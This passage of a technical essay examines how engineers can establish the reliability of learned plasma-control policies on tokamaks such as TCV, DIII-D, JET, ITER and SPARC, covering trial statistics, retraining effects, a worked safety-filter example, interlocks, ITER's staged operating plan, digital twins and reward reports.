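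Butler and Finelli also considered running several independently written programs and using a majority vote to override a faulty one. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low rates. Two programs can share a mistake in their specification, just as several neural networks can share an error in their training data.

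Their conclusion is less discouraging for a tokamak, because a disruption mainly threatens the machine and a failure rate of one in 10,000 pulses is at least feasible to test. Operators can also shorten the test by splitting it in two. Running 300 pulses without a disruption supports a disruption rate below 1%, and deliberately triggering 300 disruptions and mitigating them all supports a mitigation failure rate below 1%. This takes 600 trials instead of 30,000, though the combined confidence may be as low as 90%.

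How much it helps to trigger disruptions deliberately depends on how closely they resemble accidental ones. An operator who triggers a disruption knows when it will start, while in an accident the mitigation system has to detect the danger first. *Report of the US ITER Research Program Research Needs Workshop* (2023) calls disruptions the largest threat to ITER's research and notes that even a mitigated one takes up operating time, so 300 of them would take up a lot.

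### Why retraining weakens the evidence

Each of these trial counts applies to one policy on one machine. If a team retrains its policy after every 15 clean trials, it will have run 300 trials after 20 deployment cycles. But its current policy will have completed only 15 of them, which support an upper bound of 18% on its failure rate.

The earlier trials still have some value. Engineers can feed the recorded measurements to the new policy and compare its commands with those of the old one. If the commands are nearly the same throughout a pulse, the old result probably still applies. Once they differ substantially, the plasma would have taken a different course, which the recording can't show. The comparison is most useful after a small correction and least useful after the team adds an avoidance term, because that term is meant to change what the policy does.

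A new penalty can push the machine out of a region known to be dangerous and into an untested one. On DIII-D, for example, the most cautious tearing-avoidance policy ran into the minimum beam power. Penalising a region therefore requires checking again where the policy goes instead, even if the earlier policy had run for a long time without problems everywhere else.

Improvements to the hardware can have the same effect. After JET replaced its carbon wall with a metal one, plasmas started more easily. *Design, manufacture and initial operation of the beryllium components* (2013) describes how, within the first 100 pulses, an emergency shutdown of a coil just after a plasma had started produced a beam of electrons that melted a small spot on the inner wall. The same fault in the machine's emergency response had caused no trouble with the carbon wall, and no number of clean pulses with that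 wall could have revealed it, because a plasma would not have survived that kind of start. Engineers promptly corrected the response, and the damage did not affect later plasmas.

Slow changes, like those that spoiled a learned model's predictions on DIII-D, also matter. A tokamak that takes years to complete 30,000 pulses will change somewhat over that time, so the earliest pulses may no longer be good evidence of its current failure rate.

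Degrave and colleagues warned that training can make a policy tend to avoid unstable or poorly modelled regions but can't guarantee that it will. Engineers who need a firm limit have to enforce it outside the policy.

### A safety filter and the model inside it

A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the machine. It predicts the effect of each command and changes the command as little as possible if the prediction crosses a limit. One version uses a simple model of a plasma that has drifted upwards:

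$$z_{t+1}=a\,z_t+b\,u_t,\qquad a=e^{\lambda\,\Delta t}$$

Here $z_t$ is the displacement, $u_t$ is a command between −1 and 1, $b$ is how far a full command moves the plasma in one step, and $\lambda$ is the growth rate. The filter receives the policy's command $u_{\text{policy}}$ and solves

$$\min_{-1\le u\le 1}\ (u-u_{\text{policy}})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad a\,z_t+b\,u\le z_{\max}$$

Take the growth rate of the most elongated TCV plasma, 1,400 per second, and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so that $a$ is 1.15. Let a full command move the plasma by 0.5 millimetres, and set the limit at 3 millimetres. The plasma is at 2.8 millimetres and the policy requests +0.2, which would push it further up. The filter predicts

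$$1.15\times 2.8+0.5\times 0.2=3.32\ \text{mm}$$

and rejects the command. The permitted command closest to the request is −0.44, which brings the plasma to exactly 3 millimetres. From there, a full downward command would still bring it back to 2.95, so the filter has a permitted command at the next step too. A second constraint of the same form handles downward displacements.

The limit can't be chosen freely. A full command can hold the plasma only up to a displacement of

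$$\frac{b}{a-1}$$

which here is 3.3 millimetres. Beyond that point the plasma moves outwards faster than the coil can pull it back. A limit of 4 millimetres would let the plasma enter a state from which the filter could not rescue it.

Now suppose the true growth rate is 2,000 per second. The filter still sends −0.44, but the plasma moves to 3.2 millimetres instead of 3. The larger problem is that, at this growth rate, the coil can hold the plasma only up to 2.3 millimetres. The plasma was already unrecoverable at 2.8, where even a full downward command would have left it at 2.92, so the filter had been treating unrecoverable states as safe.

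Engineers can guard against this by designing for the highest growth rate they expect. In this example, designing for 2,000 per second would reduce the range in which the plasma may move by about a third. But engineers need to know how high the growth rate could go. In TCV pulse 81751, a small error in the plasma's position raised it about tenfold. A tenfold rise in the example would shrink the recoverable range to 0.16 millimetres, too small to be practical.

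The filter protects against some policy failures, whether they come from a badly chosen reward, too little training or an input the policy had never seen. But if the filter's model came from the training simulator, the filter and the policy share the simulator's errors. A filter based on FGE would not have accounted for TCV power supplies sticking, and would have allowed the slow approach to zero current that causes the problem.

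### Interlocks, fallback controllers and the last line of defence

An interlock requires less knowledge because it compares a measurement with a fixed limit and stops the machine, or part of it, if the measurement crosses that limit. It can enforce a coil's maximum current without a model of the plasma. PACMAN's fixed command ranges on DIII-D provide similar protection.

Stopping the hardware isn't always safe. On TCV, the disruption detector turned a planned shutdown into a real disruption. A fallback controller avoids an abrupt stop by bringing the plasma down gently, but it has to take over while the plasma is still recoverable. In the filter example with the higher growth rate, that means before 2.3 millimetres. An alarm at 3 millimetres would come too late for any controller to recover the plasma.

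When these measures fail, ITER will rely on its disruption mitigation system, which shatters frozen pellets and fires the fragments into the plasma. The added material radiates the plasma's energy over a wide area instead of letting it strike a few places. However, *The interaction of the ITER first wall with magnetic perturbations* warns that the injected impurities can greatly increase the multiplication of runaway electrons. The right amount to inject depends on the plasma, so the system relies partly on physics that researchers are still testing.

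ITER also plans to reduce the damage from a disruption by influencing where the plasma goes after the controller has lost control of it. *The 2024 New Baseline ITER Research Plan* (Yoon, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) shows a simulated 10-million-ampere plasma that would normally move down towards the divertor, the water-cooled structure that receives the exhaust heat. Coils inside the vessel can instead push it up towards a temporary wall that has no cooling water. The coils must act at least about 10 milliseconds before the current quench.

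### The case for making failures cheap

Engineers who favour learning from deployment can reasonably answer the statistics above by starting the machine below full power. If the first trials carry little energy and independent guards limit the damage, the engineers can tolerate a failure and use it to correct the simulator or the reward before they raise the power.

ITER's plan follows this reasoning, although it does not rely on a learned policy. The first research phase will last 27 months and use the temporary wall. Plasmas will run at 3.5 million amperes, then at up to 7.5 million, and later rise to 15 million in steps of about 2.5 million. For a plasma of the same size and shape, magnetic energy grows with the square of the current, so a plasma at 3.5 million amperes will hold about 5% as much as one at 15 million. Operators will measure the loads from unmitigated disruptions along the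 way and retune the control and protection systems at each of the later steps. Yoon and colleagues cite simulations in which even a disruption at 15 million amperes melts only small areas of the temporary wall during the current quench.

They also set out which parts of disruption mitigation this phase can prove before full fusion operation:

| Danger | First research phase | Full fusion operation | Can the first phase prove the mitigation? |
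|---|---|---|---|
| Current quench | 15 million amperes | 15 million amperes | Yes |
| Heat released in the thermal quench | 60 MJ | 350 MJ | Partly |
| Runaways that start from the plasma's hottest electrons | Present | Present | Yes |
| Runaways that start from the decay of tritium | Absent | Present | No |
| Runaways that start from radiation by activated machine parts | Absent | Present | No |

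The top row supports accepting some failures in early operation, because operators can test the full current on a wall that they intend to replace. No number of early pulses can test the effects in the bottom two rows, because the early plasmas contain no tritium and the machine is not yet radioactive enough to produce the last effect. In the next phase, operators plan to add tritium gradually to ordinary hydrogen plasmas, which will let them test the effect of electrons from tritium decay before full fusion power, but the last effect will still be missing.

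By then, water-cooled components will have replaced the temporary wall, and disruptions will be harder to tolerate. Yoon and colleagues write that the number of unmitigated disruptions "must be kept very low". The first campaign will largely repeat the earlier plasmas with the new components, so the plan does not rely on evidence from the old configuration carrying over in full.

Smaller tokamaks can provide some of the missing examples of failure. Loarte and colleagues want disruption detectors that work on several machines, tested on tokamaks that can routinely produce ITER-like disruptions. This would spare ITER some disruptions, but it relies on the risky assumption that the warning signs look the same on a much larger machine.

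### Learning from pulses that succeed

One plan for SPARC is to learn more from pulses that do not fail by using a *digital twin*, a simulation that engineers keep matched to one particular machine. CFS described its work with two partners on such a twin in *How NVIDIA AI and simulation libraries and Siemens tools can accelerate fusion*. Later, in October 2026, the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* listed a CFS-led twin "to simulate and optimize operations" among 12 projects that will share $159 million.

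*NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian outlet SecurityLab, describes CFS's plan in more detail. The twin would combine detailed physics programs with faster models trained on their results, and forecast a full pulse in less than 20 minutes. After each pulse, it would compare the forecast with the measurements and account for the differences in the next forecast. Researchers will first test the methods on an existing tokamak. SPARC is still under construction, so the 20-minute forecast is a target.

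Like the predict-first trials on TCV, this could expose a modelling error in a pulse that ended well. If the density rose a little further above the forecast at each power step, the engineers could correct the model before the density reached a dangerous level, without first losing a plasma. Raising the power gradually helps because each new pulse lies close to conditions for which the twin already has data.

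Constantly updating the digital twin makes gradual changes easier to catch, but sudden thresholds remain much harder to detect. The TCV power supplies worked normally until a current passed through zero too slowly, and no small error grew steadily beforehand. Constant updates also make reliability harder to measure, because if engineers retrain the policy whenever the twin changes, each version may control only a handful of pulses. Holding the policy fixed for a series of pulses would give them better evidence of its reliability, even if they kept updating the twin.

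### Keeping a record of the reward

Repeated changes also make it hard to reconstruct why a policy behaves as it does. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes documentation for this. A Reward Report sets out what the designers want the system to optimise, why they chose that objective, and how they will judge whether it works. The designers update it after deployment with the system's observed effects and the changes that followed. The paper's examples include a chatbot, a film recommender and traffic control, where the learned system changes the conditions it will face later.

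It is hard to foresee which action will lead to an unsafe event, so a list of forbidden actions written before deployment is likely to be incomplete. A command can also be harmless in most circumstances but dangerous after a particular sequence of other commands. A record of only the final command before a failure may therefore miss the cause, and engineers would also need the earlier commands and measurements.

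For a tokamak, such a report could list each avoidance term with the date it was added, the evidence behind it, and the pulses run before and after. Readers could then see which trouble-free trials used the current policy, and engineers would know which penalties to reconsider after replacing a wall or a power supply. A dated entry would also have made clear how the TCV team learned that its power supplies can stick.
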